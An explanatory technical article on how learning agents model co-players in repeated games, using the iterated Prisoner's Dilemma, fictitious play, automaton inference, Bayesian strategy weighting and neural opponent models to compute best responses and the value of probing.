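# Predicting how other learning agents will respond, and computing expected utility from the prediction

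## Choosing a policy when other agents react to it

When several agents act in the same environment, each agent's utility depends partly on what the others do, which may depend on how that agent has treated them. Drivers merging into traffic, firms setting prices and programs playing poker all face this problem. One approach is to model how the others behave, test candidate policies against the model, and adopt the policy with the highest expected utility.

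The method originated in game theory. In fictitious play, which Brown published in 1951, each player predicts the others' moves from the frequencies of their past moves and picks the best reply to those frequencies. *Autonomous Agents Modelling Other Agents* (Albrecht and Stone, 2018) surveys the techniques that followed and their uses in chess and poker programs, automated negotiation, simulated robot soccer and self-driving vehicles. It defines a model of another agent as a function that takes some part of the observed history of interaction and returns a prediction about that agent.

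The focal agent is the agent that makes the predictions and uses them to choose a policy. A co-player is any other agent whose behaviour affects the focal agent's rewards. Much of the literature uses the term "opponent" instead, although a co-player may well want the same thing as the focal agent. A simulator is the focal agent's model of a co-player.

### Games, policies and expected utility

The usual mathematical setting is the stochastic game, which goes back to Shapley (1953). *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Albrecht, Christianos and Schäfer, 2024) defines it by a finite set of agents, a finite set of environment states, a set of actions and a reward function for each agent, a probability distribution over starting states, and a rule for how states change. With one co-player, both agents observe the current state s at each step, then simultaneously choose actions, a for the focal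 agent and b for the co-player. The game moves to a next state s′ with probability P(s′ | s, a, b), and each agent receives a numerical reward that depends on the states and both actions.

A stochastic game with only one agent is a Markov decision process, the model used in ordinary reinforcement learning (learning by trial and error from rewards). If the game has only one state, it is a repeated game, in which the agents play the same game over and over.

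A policy, or strategy in the language of game theory, gives the probability of each action after each possible history:

π(a | h) for the focal agent, σ(b | h) for the co-player.

The history h contains all states and all actions of both agents so far. A policy is therefore a complete plan that covers the histories that occur and the far larger number that never will.

Rewards arrive over time, and a discount factor γ (gamma), between 0 and 1, sets how much the later ones count. The discounted sum of the focal agent's rewards along one course of play is

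u(h) = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

Albrecht and colleagues give two equivalent readings of the discount factor γ. Either the game ends after each step with probability 1 − γ, or it continues and the agent weights a reward t steps ahead by γ to the power t. With γ = 0.9, a reward ten steps away counts for about 35 per cent of its undiscounted value, and a constant reward of r in every step, forever, adds up to r/(1 − γ), or 10r. The discount factor is part of the definition of what the agent wants, so it is not a setting to tune for an algorithm's performance.

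Chance enters through the environment and through policies that randomise, so the focal agent can only maximise an average. Its expected discounted utility is

U(π, σ) = Σ Pr(h | π, σ) · u(h),

where the sum runs over all complete courses of play. In words: list every way the game could go, add up the discounted rewards in each, and weight each total by its probability. That probability is a product, the chance of the starting state times, for every step, π(a | h) · σ(b | h) · P(s′ | s, a, b).

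A best response to σ is a policy with the highest expected discounted utility against it:

BR(σ) = arg max over π of U(π, σ).

There may be several best responses. The definition holds the co-player's policy σ fixed, but the co-player can still react to the focal agent, because the history h in σ(b | h) includes the focal agent's earlier actions. Changing the focal agent's policy π can therefore change the history, and with it the co-player's actions.

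### A running example

The iterated Prisoner's Dilemma is the standard small example. In every round, each of two agents cooperates or defects. The first number in each cell is the focal agent's reward and the second is the co-player's.

| | Co-player cooperates | Co-player defects |
|---|---|---|
| Focal agent cooperates | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| Focal agent defects | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

In a single round, defection gives a higher payoff whatever the co-player does, with 5 instead of 3 if it cooperates and 1 instead of 0 if it defects. Two agents who both reason this way get 1 each when they could have had 3. *Cooperation, Conflict, and Transformative Artificial Intelligence* (Clifton, 2020) counts such a game as a social dilemma and adds the condition that steady cooperation must be worth more than being the exploiter half the time and the victim the other half. These payoffs also meet that condition,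 since steady cooperation gives 3 per round and the alternative averages 2.5.

Suppose the game repeats with discount factor γ = 0.9. Two simple policies, always cooperate and always defect, ignore the other agent's moves. Tit-for-tat cooperates in the first round and then copies the other agent's previous move. Grim trigger cooperates until the other agent defects once, then defects forever. The table gives the focal agent's expected discounted utility for each pairing.

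| Focal agent's policy | Against always cooperate | Against always defect | Against tit-for-tat | Against grim trigger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always cooperate | 30 | 0 | 30 | 30 |
| Always defect | 50 | 10 | 14 | 14 |
| Tit-for-tat | 30 | 9 | 30 | 30 |
| Grim trigger | 30 | 9 | 30 | 30 |

The 30 comes from receiving 3 in every round, which is 3/(1 − 0.9) after discounting. The 14 comes from receiving 5 in the first round, when the co-player is still cooperating, and 1 in every later round, which adds 9 after discounting. Constant defection is the best response to a co-player that never reacts, but it earns less than half of the attainable value against either of the two that do.

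How far this holds depends on γ. A cleverer way to exploit tit-for-tat than constant defection is to alternate, defecting in one round and cooperating in the next while taking the punishment. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (2026) works through an example in which alternation earns 7.81 at γ = 0.6, compared with 7.5 for constant cooperation. At γ = 0.8, alternation earns 13.9 and constant cooperation earns 15. Cooperation is a best response to tit-for-tat only when γ is at least 2/3. Against grim trigger, 1/2 is enough, because grim trigger never forgives, whereas tit-for-tat stops punishing after one round of renewed cooperation. At γ = 0.9, both conditions hold comfortably, and alternation against tit-for-tat earns 26.3, less than constant cooperation.

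### What changes when the co-player learns

Ordinary reinforcement learning assumes a stationary environment, one in which the same action in the same state always has the same distribution of consequences. An agent that takes no account of its co-player folds the co-player's behaviour into the environment. If the co-player looks only at the current state, the focal agent in effect faces the transition rule

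P′(s′ | s, a) = Σ σ(b | s) · P(s′ | s, a, b), summed over the co-player's actions b.

As long as σ is fixed, so is P′, and the theory of Markov decision processes applies. When the co-player learns, σ and P′ both change, so the focal agent's earlier estimates of an action's value are for an environment that has since changed. A repeated game has only one state, so its transitions can't change, but the average reward of each action still does. If the co-player is also adjusting to the focal agent, the two agents' policies can cycle as each adapts to the other.

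A co-player can react without causing any of this. Tit-for-tat changes its move constantly but never its rule. If the focal agent counts its own last move as part of the state, a tit-for-tat co-player becomes a stationary environment with two states, "about to cooperate" and "about to defect". Write V(C) and V(D) for the most that the focal agent can earn from each. Then

V(C) = max(3 + 0.9·V(C), 5 + 0.9·V(D))

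V(D) = max(0 + 0.9·V(C), 1 + 0.9·V(D)).

In each line the first option is to cooperate and the second is to defect. The solution is V(C) = 30 and V(D) = 27. Defecting once and then returning to cooperation earns 5 + 0.9 × 27 = 29.3, which is 0.7 less than cooperating throughout. Equations like these, which express the value of a state in terms of the values of the states that can follow it, are called Bellman equations. *Symmetric equilibrium of multi-agent reinforcement learning in repeated prisoner's dilemma* (2021) uses them to find optimal replies to several fixed strategies, and the optimal reply to grim trigger is grim trigger itself. The approach extends to any co-player with a finite memory. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* explains that if each of n − 1 co-players is a machine with k internal states, the focal agent can find a best response by solving an ordinary decision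 problem with k to the power n − 1 states.

The focal agent cannot enlarge the state in this way when the co-player changes its rule in ways the focal agent does not track. Albrecht and colleagues note that the usual conditions for reinforcement learning to converge generally fail in this case, and that the known guarantees cover only restricted classes of games, in some cases games with two agents and two actions each. Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues (2025) call the stationarity assumption invalid for multi-agent systems in *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence*, a theoretical work from Google. They expect the assumption to cause the most problems where agents' interests partly coincide and partly conflict, as in the Prisoner's Dilemma.

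Agents that ignore their co-players' learning lose the assurance of a good result, but they sometimes get one anyway. Albrecht and colleagues cite a 2021 comparison by Papoudakis and others in which such agents often did about as well as purpose-built multi-agent algorithms. They also describe an idealised analysis from 2010, by Wunder, Littman and Babes, of two such agents playing the Prisoner's Dilemma. The agents' behaviour may never stabilise, yet their average reward can be higher than under mutual defection.

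### Three things to predict about a co-player

The focal agent can predict the co-player's next action, how the co-player will react to a history of play, or how learning will change the co-player's policy. These predictions differ in how much of the focal agent's influence on the co-player they capture.

Action prediction gives a probability for each move the other agent could make in the next round. Suppose the focal agent expects cooperation with probability p. Its expected payoff is then 3p if it cooperates and 5p + 1(1 − p), or 1 + 4p, if it defects. Defecting is better by 1 + p, which is positive for every p. An agent that decides by such forecasts alone will therefore defect in every round, however accurate the forecasts are.

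Suppose a focal agent estimates p from past frequencies and faces tit-for-tat after a long run of mutual cooperation. It sets p close to 1 and defects, expecting a reward of 5 in every future round and about 50 in total, but it gets only 14. As the defections accumulate, its estimate of p falls towards 0 and its forecasts become correct, but it keeps defecting because defection is also the better reply to a defector. It cannot learn from its data that one round of cooperation would restore the rewards of 3. Albrecht and colleagues therefore describe the best reply in fictitious play as myopic when the game repeats, though they note that its inventors meant it for games without repetition. Action prediction is enough in those games, or when the co-player does not react.

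Reaction prediction estimates the whole function σ(b | h), or enough of it to predict what the co-player would do after histories that have not happened yet. The focal agent can then add its own intended moves to the history and predict the co-player's response. For example, if it defects now, tit-for-tat defects next. These predictions make it possible to compare 30 with 14. The co-player's policy stays fixed throughout, and the focal agent influences the co-player's moves only by changing the history that the policy responds to.

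Learning prediction forecasts how a co-player's policy will change. A learning rule maps the co-player's current policy and experience to a new policy. That experience includes the focal agent's behavior, so the focal agent influences the new policy. In the running example, always cooperating and playing tit-for-tat both give the focal agent 30 against a fixed tit-for-tat policy, so reaction prediction alone cannot separate them. The two choices can lead to different results if the co-player starts with tit-for-tat but occasionally tries other policies and keeps those that score higher. If the focal agent always cooperates, the co-player can discover that constant defection scores 50, and if it settles on that policy, the focal agent gets 0 per round. If the focal agent plays tit-for-tat, the co-player finds that constant defection scores 14 and has reason to keep cooperating.

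The distinction between reacting and learning depends partly on how the co-player is described. Albrecht and Stone note that the literature has no single meaning for a "changing" agent. If the history goes back to the co-player's first experience, then its starting policy and learning rule together form one fixed policy, and learning is a kind of reaction. Treating learning separately is still useful because a learning rule may take only a few lines to state, while the equivalent table of reactions would be far too long to write out.

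### Averaging past rewards or simulating future ones

Clifton distinguishes two ways an agent can estimate the value of its actions. A model-free agent learns the expected values of its actions from the rewards they generate, as in most deep reinforcement learning. A model-based agent uses an explicit model of the world to simulate an action's effects and compute its value. The economists Camerer and Ho, whom Clifton cites, made a similar distinction in their work on human learning between a "law of actual effect" and a "law of simulated effect". Meulemans and colleagues distinguish retrospective learning, which improves a policy on past data, from prospective learning, which improves it for a predicted future.

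A model-free agent that remembers the previous round can learn to cooperate with a fixed tit-for-tat co-player, because the two-state problem above is an ordinary Markov decision process. An agent without that memory credits each reward to its action in the same round, although the co-player's move in that round was a response to the agent's previous action. Even with adequate memory, a model-free agent detects a change in its co-player only after the change has begun to affect its rewards.

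Model-free methods also have to explore with the real co-player, typically by trying an occasional random action. Albrecht and colleagues point out that an agent exploring this way will eventually defect, and that if the co-player plays grim trigger, a single defection ends cooperation permanently. From the round of that defection on, the focal agent can get at most 14 instead of 30. A model-based agent can test a defection in a rollout, a single simulated course of play, without affecting the real co-player. This works only if the simulator already contains the right reply to a defection that has never happened, and a record of unbroken cooperation is equally consistent with always cooperate, tit-for-tat and grim trigger.

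## Building a model of the other agent

A simulator takes in a history of play and, in some designs, a move the focal agent is considering, and returns a probability for each of the co-player's actions. It computes these probabilities using quantities that the focal agent fits to data, which may be a table of counts, the states of a small finite-state machine, weights on candidate strategies or the parameters of a neural network.

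Every design assumes something about the co-player before any data arrive. Albrecht and Stone point out that assuming a deterministic co-player, which always makes the same move after the same history, makes learning much easier but rules out mistakes and deliberate randomising. The focal agent also has to guess what the co-player bases its decisions on, such as the last move, the last ten moves or a running average. A model that leaves out the relevant factors can predict very badly.

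### Counting actions

Fictitious play keeps one counter for each of the co-player's actions. *Consistent Opponent Modeling in Imperfect-Information Games* (Ganzfried, 2025) describes a version in which every counter starts at a positive number α instead of zero. Each time the co-player takes an action, that action's counter goes up by one. The predicted probability of an action is its counter divided by the sum of all the counters. Suppose α is 1 in rock-paper-scissors and the co-player has played rock seven times, paper twice and scissors once. The counters are then 8, 3 and 2, so the predicted probability of rock is 8/13, or about 0.62.

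The starting values are a prior, the focal agent's belief before it sees any data, and their influence fades as the counts grow. If the co-player draws its actions from fixed probabilities, the prediction converges to those probabilities.

With only one set of counters, the focal agent can predict the other agent's actions but not its reactions. To predict reactions, it can keep a separate set for each situation, such as one for each outcome of the previous round. Against tit-for-tat, the counters for rounds that follow the focal agent's own defection then record only defections, and the other counters record only cooperation. This requires more data. One round of the Prisoner's Dilemma has 4 possible outcomes, but the last four rounds have 256 and the last ten have over a million, so most counters would never change from their starting values.

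### Inferring a finite automaton

A finite automaton is a machine with a limited number of internal states. In a model of a co-player, each state prescribes one action, and the current state and the focal agent's move together determine the next state. Tit-for-tat and grim trigger each need only two states, although grim trigger can react to a defection from a thousand rounds ago.

In *Learning Models of Intelligent Agents*, Carmel and Markovitch (1996) infer such a machine from its inputs and outputs, then compute the best strategy against it. Their algorithm modifies Angluin's L* (1987). *Limitations of Learning in Automata-Based Systems* (Oliveira, 2010) describes the procedure that both algorithms share. The focal agent keeps a table in which each row stands for a sequence of its own moves since the start, and each column stands for a test, which is a further sequence of moves (possibly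 empty). Each cell records what the co-player does after the row's moves followed by the column's. If two sequences have identical rows, the focal agent treats them as leading to the same state.

1. The focal agent enters every sequence it has played so far as a main row, with the empty test as the only column. Below the main rows it enters every extension of them by one move.
2. It looks for two main rows that are identical but cease to be so when the same move follows both. Such rows cannot belong to the same state, so it adds a test that separates them and looks again.
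3. It looks for an extension whose row matches no main row. That extension leads to a state the model still lacks, so it becomes a main row and gets extensions of its own.
4. When neither search finds anything, each distinct main row is a state and the extensions show which move leads where.

The table below gives the cells for the empty test, for three strategies from the running example.

| Focal agent's moves so far | Always cooperate | Tit-for-tat | Grim trigger |
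|---|---|---|---|
| None | Cooperates | Cooperates | Cooperates |
| Cooperate | Cooperates | Cooperates | Cooperates |
| Defect | Cooperates | Defects | Defects |
| Defect, then cooperate | Cooperates | Cooperates | Defects |
| Defect twice | Cooperates | Defects | Defects |

The always-cooperate strategy yields one state, and the other two strategies yield two each. Tit-for-tat and grim trigger differ only in the fourth row, where tit-for-tat returns to its cooperating state after renewed cooperation, while grim trigger stays in its defecting state.

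Angluin's algorithm relies on a teacher who fills in any cell on request and supplies a counterexample if the finished machine is wrong. Carmel and Markovitch's agent has no teacher, so it must predict the cells that its own play has not filled. Oliveira examined a more favourable case, in which the agent gets a correct answer to every question but must choose the questions itself, and found that it can still learn the wrong machine. In one of his examples, the real machine has five states, but its first outputs are all the same, so a one-state machine fits them. When a later move produces a different output, the agent revises its table and arrives at a three-state machine. This machine passes both checks but is still wrong, because the agent never asked about the sequences that would have exposed the error. Oliveira proves that looking far enough ahead is enough to find the right machine.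 In his tests, computing time grew polynomially with the number of states but exponentially with the number of agents.

Albrecht and Stone report that learning an automaton is NP-complete, so no known method solves every case in polynomial time. Angluin's algorithm does run in polynomial time, but only because the learner can choose the inputs and receives counterexamples, neither of which is possible for an agent that has only a record of past play.

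### Weighting candidate strategies by Bayes' rule

The focal agent can keep a list of candidate strategies instead of committing to one model, and weight each candidate by how well it has predicted the co-player so far. Under Bayes' rule, a candidate's new weight is its old weight times the probability it gave to the action the co-player took, rescaled so that all weights add up to 1. In Kalai and Lehrer's "rational learning" (1993), players do this over a whole space of strategies.

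The three candidates below come from one of Ganzfried's examples. They start with equal weights, and the co-player then plays rock.

| Candidate's probabilities of rock, paper, scissors | Weight before | Old weight × probability of rock | Weight after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5, 0.3, 0.2 | 0.333 | 0.167 | 0.5 |
| 0.3, 0.5, 0.2 | 0.333 | 0.100 | 0.3 |
| 0.2, 0.3, 0.5 | 0.333 | 0.067 | 0.2 |

The predicted probability of rock in the next round is the weighted average of the candidates' probabilities. It rises from 0.33 to 0.38.

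In a single round, the focal agent loses nothing by replacing the whole list with this average. In a longer game, however, averaging the action probabilities separately at each decision point does not generally preserve expected payoffs, as Ganzfried notes. Suppose the focal agent assigns equal probability to its co-player in the Prisoner's Dilemma always cooperating or always defecting. Tit-for-tat earns 30 against the cooperator and 9 against the defector, so its expected discounted utility is 19.5. If the focal agent instead averages the candidates round by round, it gets a co-player that was not on the list, one that flips a coin every round, and against which tit-for-tat earns 21.75. The focal agent avoids this error by drawing one candidate at the start of each rollout and keeping it to the end.

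### Strategies that drift

Both counting and Bayesian weighting, as described so far, assume that the co-player's strategy stays the same. Weinberg and Rosenschein, in *Best-Response Multiagent Learning in Non-Stationary Environments* (2004), relax this assumption for co-players whose strategies change but approach a limit. The strategy may keep changing forever, as long as the probability that it is far from the limit shrinks towards zero. Their algorithm, the NSCP learner (for "non-stationary converging policies"), does not require the limit in advance, but it does assume that the strategy stays constant for a known number of rounds at a time, possibly just one.

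The NSCP learner models its co-players by taking the plain average of their past action frequencies in each state, as in fictitious play. Weinberg and Rosenschein prove that data from abandoned strategies don't spoil the estimate in the long run, because the co-players' strategies change less and less, so older observations describe the current strategy better and better. The algorithm also learns a table of Q-values. A Q-value is the expected discounted utility of a combination of actions in a state, assuming that the focal agent plays its best response from then on. These values converge with probability 1 to the correct ones for the co-players' limiting strategies.

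The guarantee does not bound how long this takes. Suppose a co-player cooperates with probability 0.5 + 0.5/n in the nth period, which starts at 1 and approaches 0.5. In the tenth period the true probability is 0.55, but the average over the first ten periods is about 0.65. By the hundredth period, the figures are 0.505 and about 0.526. The theorem does not cover a co-player whose strategy keeps cycling, because that strategy never converges. The definition also lets the strategy depend only on time and the current state, not on the focal agent's past behavior. The focal agent therefore cannot use this model to predict how it will influence what the co-player learns. To do that, it needs a model of the co-player's learning rule.

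### Learned representations

Counters and small automata are impractical when the states are images or positions on a football pitch. Neural models instead use an encoder network to compress the focal agent's history of observations and actions into a vector of numbers, called an embedding. A decoder network predicts some feature of the episode from the embedding. Training the two networks together makes the embedding retain information that helps with that prediction. The focal agent's policy takes the embedding as an extra input, so it can play differently against different co-players.

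The designer has to decide what the vector should predict. *Generalized Intention Modeling in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Odrowaz-Sypniewski, Bayrooti and colleagues, 2026) argues that no single choice suits every game. For example, the next action matters most in rock-paper-scissors, while chess requires predicting positions further ahead. The paper's method, MIX, trains four encoders, one each for the co-player's actions, the co-player's observations, future states and the focal agent's own future rewards. A gating network, trained together with the policy, learns how much of each encoder's output to pass on.

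MIX was compared with three earlier methods that fix the target in advance. LIAM uses the co-player's next action and current observation, MeLIBA uses the co-player's actions, and OMG uses a future state. In Kuhn poker, a simplified three-card game, MIX and LIAM did best. OMG did well in a food-gathering game in which the agent sees everything, but in a predator-prey game with a restricted view it could do worse than an agent with no model of its opponents. MIX beat all the others in a football scenario with six opponents. Each of MIX's four encoders did poorly in at least one environment when used alone, but in Kuhn poker one of them did at least as well as the full mixture.

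The encoder trained on the focal agent's own rewards produces a vector that also contains information about the co-player. Odrowaz-Sypniewski and colleagues trained a linear classifier to identify the current co-player from this vector, and its accuracy was well above chance in all three environments they tried.

The co-players in these experiments came from fixed sets of unchanging policies, and training required access to their observations and actions. MIX also discards its decoders after training, so the focal agent keeps a policy that adapts to the co-player but has no forecast with which to test a different policy.

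### Conjectures

In game theory, a conjecture is a prediction of how another player would respond to a particular action of one's own. Morri, Abusitta and colleagues (2026) build one from neural networks in *Cooperation Without Shared Rewards via Reciprocal Q-Augmentation*. An encoder summarises the states and both agents' past actions, and a second network turns the summary into a probability distribution from which the agent draws a vector z. The conjecture takes a candidate action a, the state s and the vector z, and returns a probability c(b | a, s, z) for each action b of the co-player.

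Training minimises the sum of two terms. The first is −log c(b | a, s, z) for the actions the agents took, which is large when the conjecture gave the co-player's action a low probability. The second penalises jumps in z between consecutive steps, on the assumption that the co-player's disposition changes gradually.

The loss pairs the two agents' actions from the same step. When moves are simultaneous, the co-player cannot see the focal agent's move before choosing its own. Any correlation between their actions in the conjecture must therefore come from their shared history, for instance because both agents tend to cooperate during the same periods. The correlation may not hold when the focal agent acts differently than usual, which is when a true prediction of the co-player's reaction would be most useful.

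The agent uses the conjecture to put itself in the co-player's place. It does not know the co-player's rewards, so it applies its own Q-function with the roles exchanged:

Q^C(s, a, b) = Q(s, a, b) + α · Q(s, c(a), a),

where c(a) is the predicted response to a and α sets the weight of the added term. The sum roughly approximates the two agents' combined reward, and a policy trained on it cooperates. Replacing the plus sign with a minus gives Q^D, which trains a policy that harms the co-player. The agents need the same actions and the same ranking of outcomes, but their payoffs may differ in size.

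We can see the effect in the running example by setting α to 1, counting only the current round and assuming that the conjecture is right. Against a cooperator, cooperation is worth 3 + 3 = 6 to the agent and defection 5 + 0 = 5. Against a defector, cooperation is worth 0 + 5 = 5 and defection 1 + 1 = 2. The agent therefore cooperates in both cases, which makes it easy to exploit. With the minus sign, it defects in both cases.

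Morri and colleagues observed this exploitation when they paired the purely cooperative version with an agent trained by PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm. In their Prisoner's Dilemma, where mutual cooperation gives each agent a reward of 3, the cooperative agent got 0.7 per round and the PPO agent got 3.7. To counter it, they added a rule inspired by tit-for-tat, in which the agent keeps a running total of how far the co-player's actions fall short of the value it would expect from a cooperative partner. When the total passes a threshold, the agent follows its defecting policy for a set number of steps and then returns to cooperation.

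They tested the switching agent against PPO in three repeated games: the Prisoner's Dilemma, the Stag Hunt, and the Traveler's Dilemma. In the Stag Hunt, hunting together earns the highest reward, but hunting alone lowers a player's reward. In the Traveler's Dilemma, each player gains by naming a slightly lower number than the other. The figures are the two agents' combined rewards at the end of training.

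| Game | Highest possible | PPO with PPO | PPO with pretrained switching agent | PPO with switching agent learning at the same time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's Dilemma | 6 | 2 | 5.99 | 5.99 |
| Stag Hunt | 8 | 4 | 8.00 | 7.98 |
| Traveler's Dilemma | 20 | 14 | 19.3 | 16.8 |

The results are less clear in CleanUp-Lite, a small grid world in which agents are rewarded for picking apples but not for cleaning the river, which they must do to make the apples grow. Two PPO agents reached a combined reward of 14, PPO with the switching agent reached 16, and PPO with the purely cooperative agent reached 18. The spread across five runs was between 2 and 5, so the order could be due to chance. The switching agent mostly punished its partner by zapping it, which stops the partner from acting for five rounds, so less cleaning gets done.

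These experiments compare complete algorithms, so they do not show how much of the gain comes from the conjecture and how much from the punishment rule. The method also covers only two players, where it is always clear whom to punish.

### What the record cannot settle

Suppose the focal agent and its co-player have both cooperated from the start. This history fills only the first two rows of the table of automata above, where the three strategies agree. Bayes' rule can't separate the strategies, because all three gave every observed action a probability of 1. After a thousand rounds, their weights are in the same proportion as at the beginning. But the missing rows determine whether constant defection is the best choice or a serious mistake.

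Off-path behaviour is what a co-player would do in situations that have not occurred, and each kind of model predicts it from its own assumptions. If two agents have always cooperated, a model that counts the co-player's actions still has its starting counts for the rounds after a defection. If those counts are equal, it predicts cooperation and defection with equal probability. An automaton learner that prefers the smallest machine fitting the data settles on a one-state machine that always cooperates, and the best response to that machine is to defect forever. A Bayesian agent keeps its prior relative weights on strategies that differ only after a defection, and a neural network extrapolates from the co-players in its training data. More rounds of mutual cooperation will not correct any of these predictions.

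The focal agent can use knowledge from outside the record, such as how similar agents have behaved or what the co-player is trying to achieve. Otherwise it has to experiment. Defecting once and then cooperating once is enough to tell the three strategies apart, as the table of automata shows. But against grim trigger, this experiment permanently ends cooperation, so the focal agent has to weigh what it would learn against what it might lose. An algorithm by Carmel and Markovitch (1998) does this for each action.

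### When the co-player's information is hidden

In poker, the focal agent often cannot tell which situation the co-player was in, because a co-player that folds doesn't reveal its card. In Kuhn poker, for example, a focal agent that bets with the king and sees a fold doesn't know whether to record the fold under the queen or the jack. It therefore can't count the co-player's actions at each decision point.

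Bayesian weighting still works in principle, because each candidate strategy assigns a probability to what the focal agent did observe. Since there are infinitely many strategies, the usual method, Bayesian Best Response, draws a small sample of them before play and updates only their weights. Ganzfried calls a modelling method consistent if its model converges on the true strategy of an unchanging co-player, whatever sample the method draws. He shows that Bayesian Best Response is not consistent even in rock-paper-scissors.

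One way to fail is that the truth lies outside the range of the sample. The three candidates in the earlier table never play rock more than half the time, so no weighted average of them can match a co-player that plays it 80 per cent of the time. It is more surprising that the method can fail when a suitable average exists. Ganzfried takes a co-player that plays each action with probability 1/3, and the candidates (0.2, 0.4, 0.4), (0.6, 0.3, 0.1) and (0.2, 0.3, 0.5), whose plain average is exactly right. After t rounds in which the three actions occur equally often, the candidates' weights are proportional to

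0.032^(t/3), 0.018^(t/3) and 0.030^(t/3),

where each base is the product of a candidate's three probabilities. After 300 rounds the last candidate has less than 0.2 per cent of the first one's weight, and the middle one has practically none. Bayes' rule looks for the one candidate most likely to have produced all the data, so it does not preserve the mixture that fits them best. The focal agent ends up certain that its co-player plays rock only a fifth of the time. It answers with scissors, expecting to gain 0.2 per round (with 1 for a win and −1 for a loss), and gains nothing on average.

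A wrong model can also lead to the right action. Against the co-player that plays rock 80 per cent of the time, the weights converge on the candidate that plays rock 50 per cent of the time, but paper is the best response to both.

Ganzfried's own algorithm searches the whole space of strategies for the most probable one, given the prior and the observations. He represents a strategy by the probabilities of complete sequences of the co-player's actions. Under suitable priors, the problem then has a single peak, so hill climbing from any starting point finds the best solution. He tested the algorithm in Kuhn poker against 100 randomly drawn opponents, for 3,000 hands each. By the last hand it earned an average of 0.573 per hand, where the initial stake is 1. A perfect best response would have earned 0.576, and Bayesian Best Response with ten sampled strategies earned 0.557. An equilibrium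 strategy, which doesn't model the opponent, earned 0.173, even though Ganzfried picked the most profitable one for each opponent. In this small game, modeling the opponent at all therefore raised earnings far more than making the model consistent did.

Even his algorithm converges to the co-player's true strategy only if the observations together are enough to determine that strategy, and the focal agent keeps making the moves that produce them in a share of hands that does not shrink toward zero. Playing the best response to the current model does not ensure that the agent keeps making those moves. If it always bets with the king because that is the best response to its model, it never sees what the co-player would have done after a check.

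## Computing expected utility from the model

A focal agent that has fitted its simulator often ends up with several candidate strategies σ₁, σ₂, … and a weight for each. It will face only one of them and doesn't know which. The value of a policy is therefore its expected discounted utility against each candidate, weighted by that candidate's probability:

U(π) = w₁ · U(π, σ₁) + w₂ · U(π, σ₂) + …

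The same π appears in every term because the focal agent must commit to a policy before it knows which candidate it faces. Its moves can still differ between candidates, since a policy depends on the history and the histories diverge once the candidates act differently. A policy can also experiment in the early rounds and use the results later, and the formula already includes the benefit of this learning.

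Suppose that in the running example, with γ = 0.9, the co-player plays tit-for-tat with probability 0.9 and otherwise always cooperates. Constant cooperation is worth 30. Constant defection is worth 0.9 × 14 + 0.1 × 50 = 17.6. A focal agent that knew the co-player's strategy would cooperate with tit-for-tat and exploit the cooperator, for an average of 0.9 × 30 + 0.1 × 50 = 32. Finding out which strategy it faces can therefore add at most 2 to the value of constant cooperation, and the reward the focal agent loses while experimenting reduces that gain.

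### Exact solution against an automaton

If the simulator is a single finite automaton, the focal agent can compute its best response exactly by treating the automaton's internal state as part of the environment's state, as it did with tit-for-tat. For example, a grid world with 100 positions and a five-state co-player becomes a single-agent decision problem with 500 states.

Value iteration, a standard method for such problems, starts with a value of 0 for every state and repeatedly applies the Bellman equations. Each pass adds one more round to the horizon. Here is how it works against tit-for-tat.

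| Rounds left | Value when tit-for-tat is about to cooperate | Value when tit-for-tat is about to defect | Best move in both states |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 1 | Defect |
| 2 | 7.5 | 4.5 | Cooperate |
| 3 | 9.75 | 6.75 | Cooperate |
| No limit | 30 | 27 | Cooperate |

Cooperation is better when two or more rounds are left, but defection is better in the last round because the co-player can't retaliate. Each pass multiplies the remaining error by γ, and after 50 passes the first value is 29.86.

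*Strategic Best-Response Learning in Multiagent Systems* (2012) calls a best response "strategic" if it maximises rewards over many steps, unlike the "tactical" best response of ordinary game theory. It shows that the same reduction works for learning a strategic best response to any co-player that looks back a limited number of rounds, whether or not the game has a fixed end.

With several candidates, the focal agent must track the internal state of each and the current weights. Deterministic candidates make the weights easy to track, because each observed action either rules a candidate out or leaves its weight relative to the other remaining candidates unchanged. The number of combinations of internal states is a bigger obstacle, since ten candidates with five states each can have almost ten million.

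### Recursion over states and beliefs

In general, the focal agent's position consists of the history h and its current weights w. The value of a position satisfies

V(h, w) = max over a of Σ Pr(b | h, w) · [r(a, b) + γ · V(h′, w′)],

where the sum runs over the co-player's actions b. The probability of b is the weighted average of the candidates' predictions, h′ is the history with the new round added, and w′ contains the weights after an update by Bayes' rule. An action therefore affects the total through its immediate reward r, through the history that the co-player will react to, and through the beliefs that the focal agent will hold when it next has to choose.

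The two-candidate example is small enough to solve by hand. Let p be the probability of tit-for-tat, which can change only if the focal agent defects. In one probe, the agent defects in round 1, cooperates in round 2, and from round 3 plays the best response to the strategy that round 2 revealed. The table gives the agent's reward in each round and the discounted total, and includes grim trigger for later comparison.

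| Co-player | Round 1 | Round 2 | Each later round | Discounted total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tit-for-tat | 5 | 0 | 3 | 5 + 0 + 0.81 × 30 = 29.3 |
| Always cooperate | 5 | 3 | 5 | 5 + 2.7 + 0.81 × 50 = 48.2 |
| Grim trigger | 5 | 0 | 1 | 5 + 0 + 0.81 × 10 = 13.1 |

Against the two original candidates, the probe's expected utility is 29.3p + 48.2(1 − p), which exceeds 30 whenever p is below 0.963. Even a focal agent that is 95 per cent sure of facing tit-for-tat should therefore defect once, because it loses only 0.7 points if it is right and gains 18.2 if it is wrong. At p = 0.9 the probe's expected utility is 31.19, a gain of 1.19 out of the 2 points that advance knowledge would add.

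The recursion also shows whether the focal agent can do better than this probe. After defecting in round 1, it must choose its next move before it sees the co-player's. Counted from round 2, the expected utility is 27p + 48(1 − p) if it cooperates and 25.3p + 50(1 − p) if it defects again. Cooperating is better when p is above 0.54, because it restores mutual cooperation with tit-for-tat one round sooner. Otherwise, the focal agent should defect in both rounds. The co-player's move in round 2 gives the focal agent the same information whichever move it chooses.

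If the probe is worth doing, the focal agent should do it immediately. Waiting a round brings no new information and changes a value of x into 3 + 0.9x, which is lower than x whenever x is above 30.

### Experiments that cannot be undone

The probe loses little utility against tit-for-tat, because tit-for-tat cooperates again once the other player does. Against grim trigger, the probe earns at most 13.1, less than half of what constant cooperation would earn. If grim trigger and always cooperate are the only candidate strategies, the probe has a higher expected utility than constant cooperation only when the probability of grim trigger is below 0.52.

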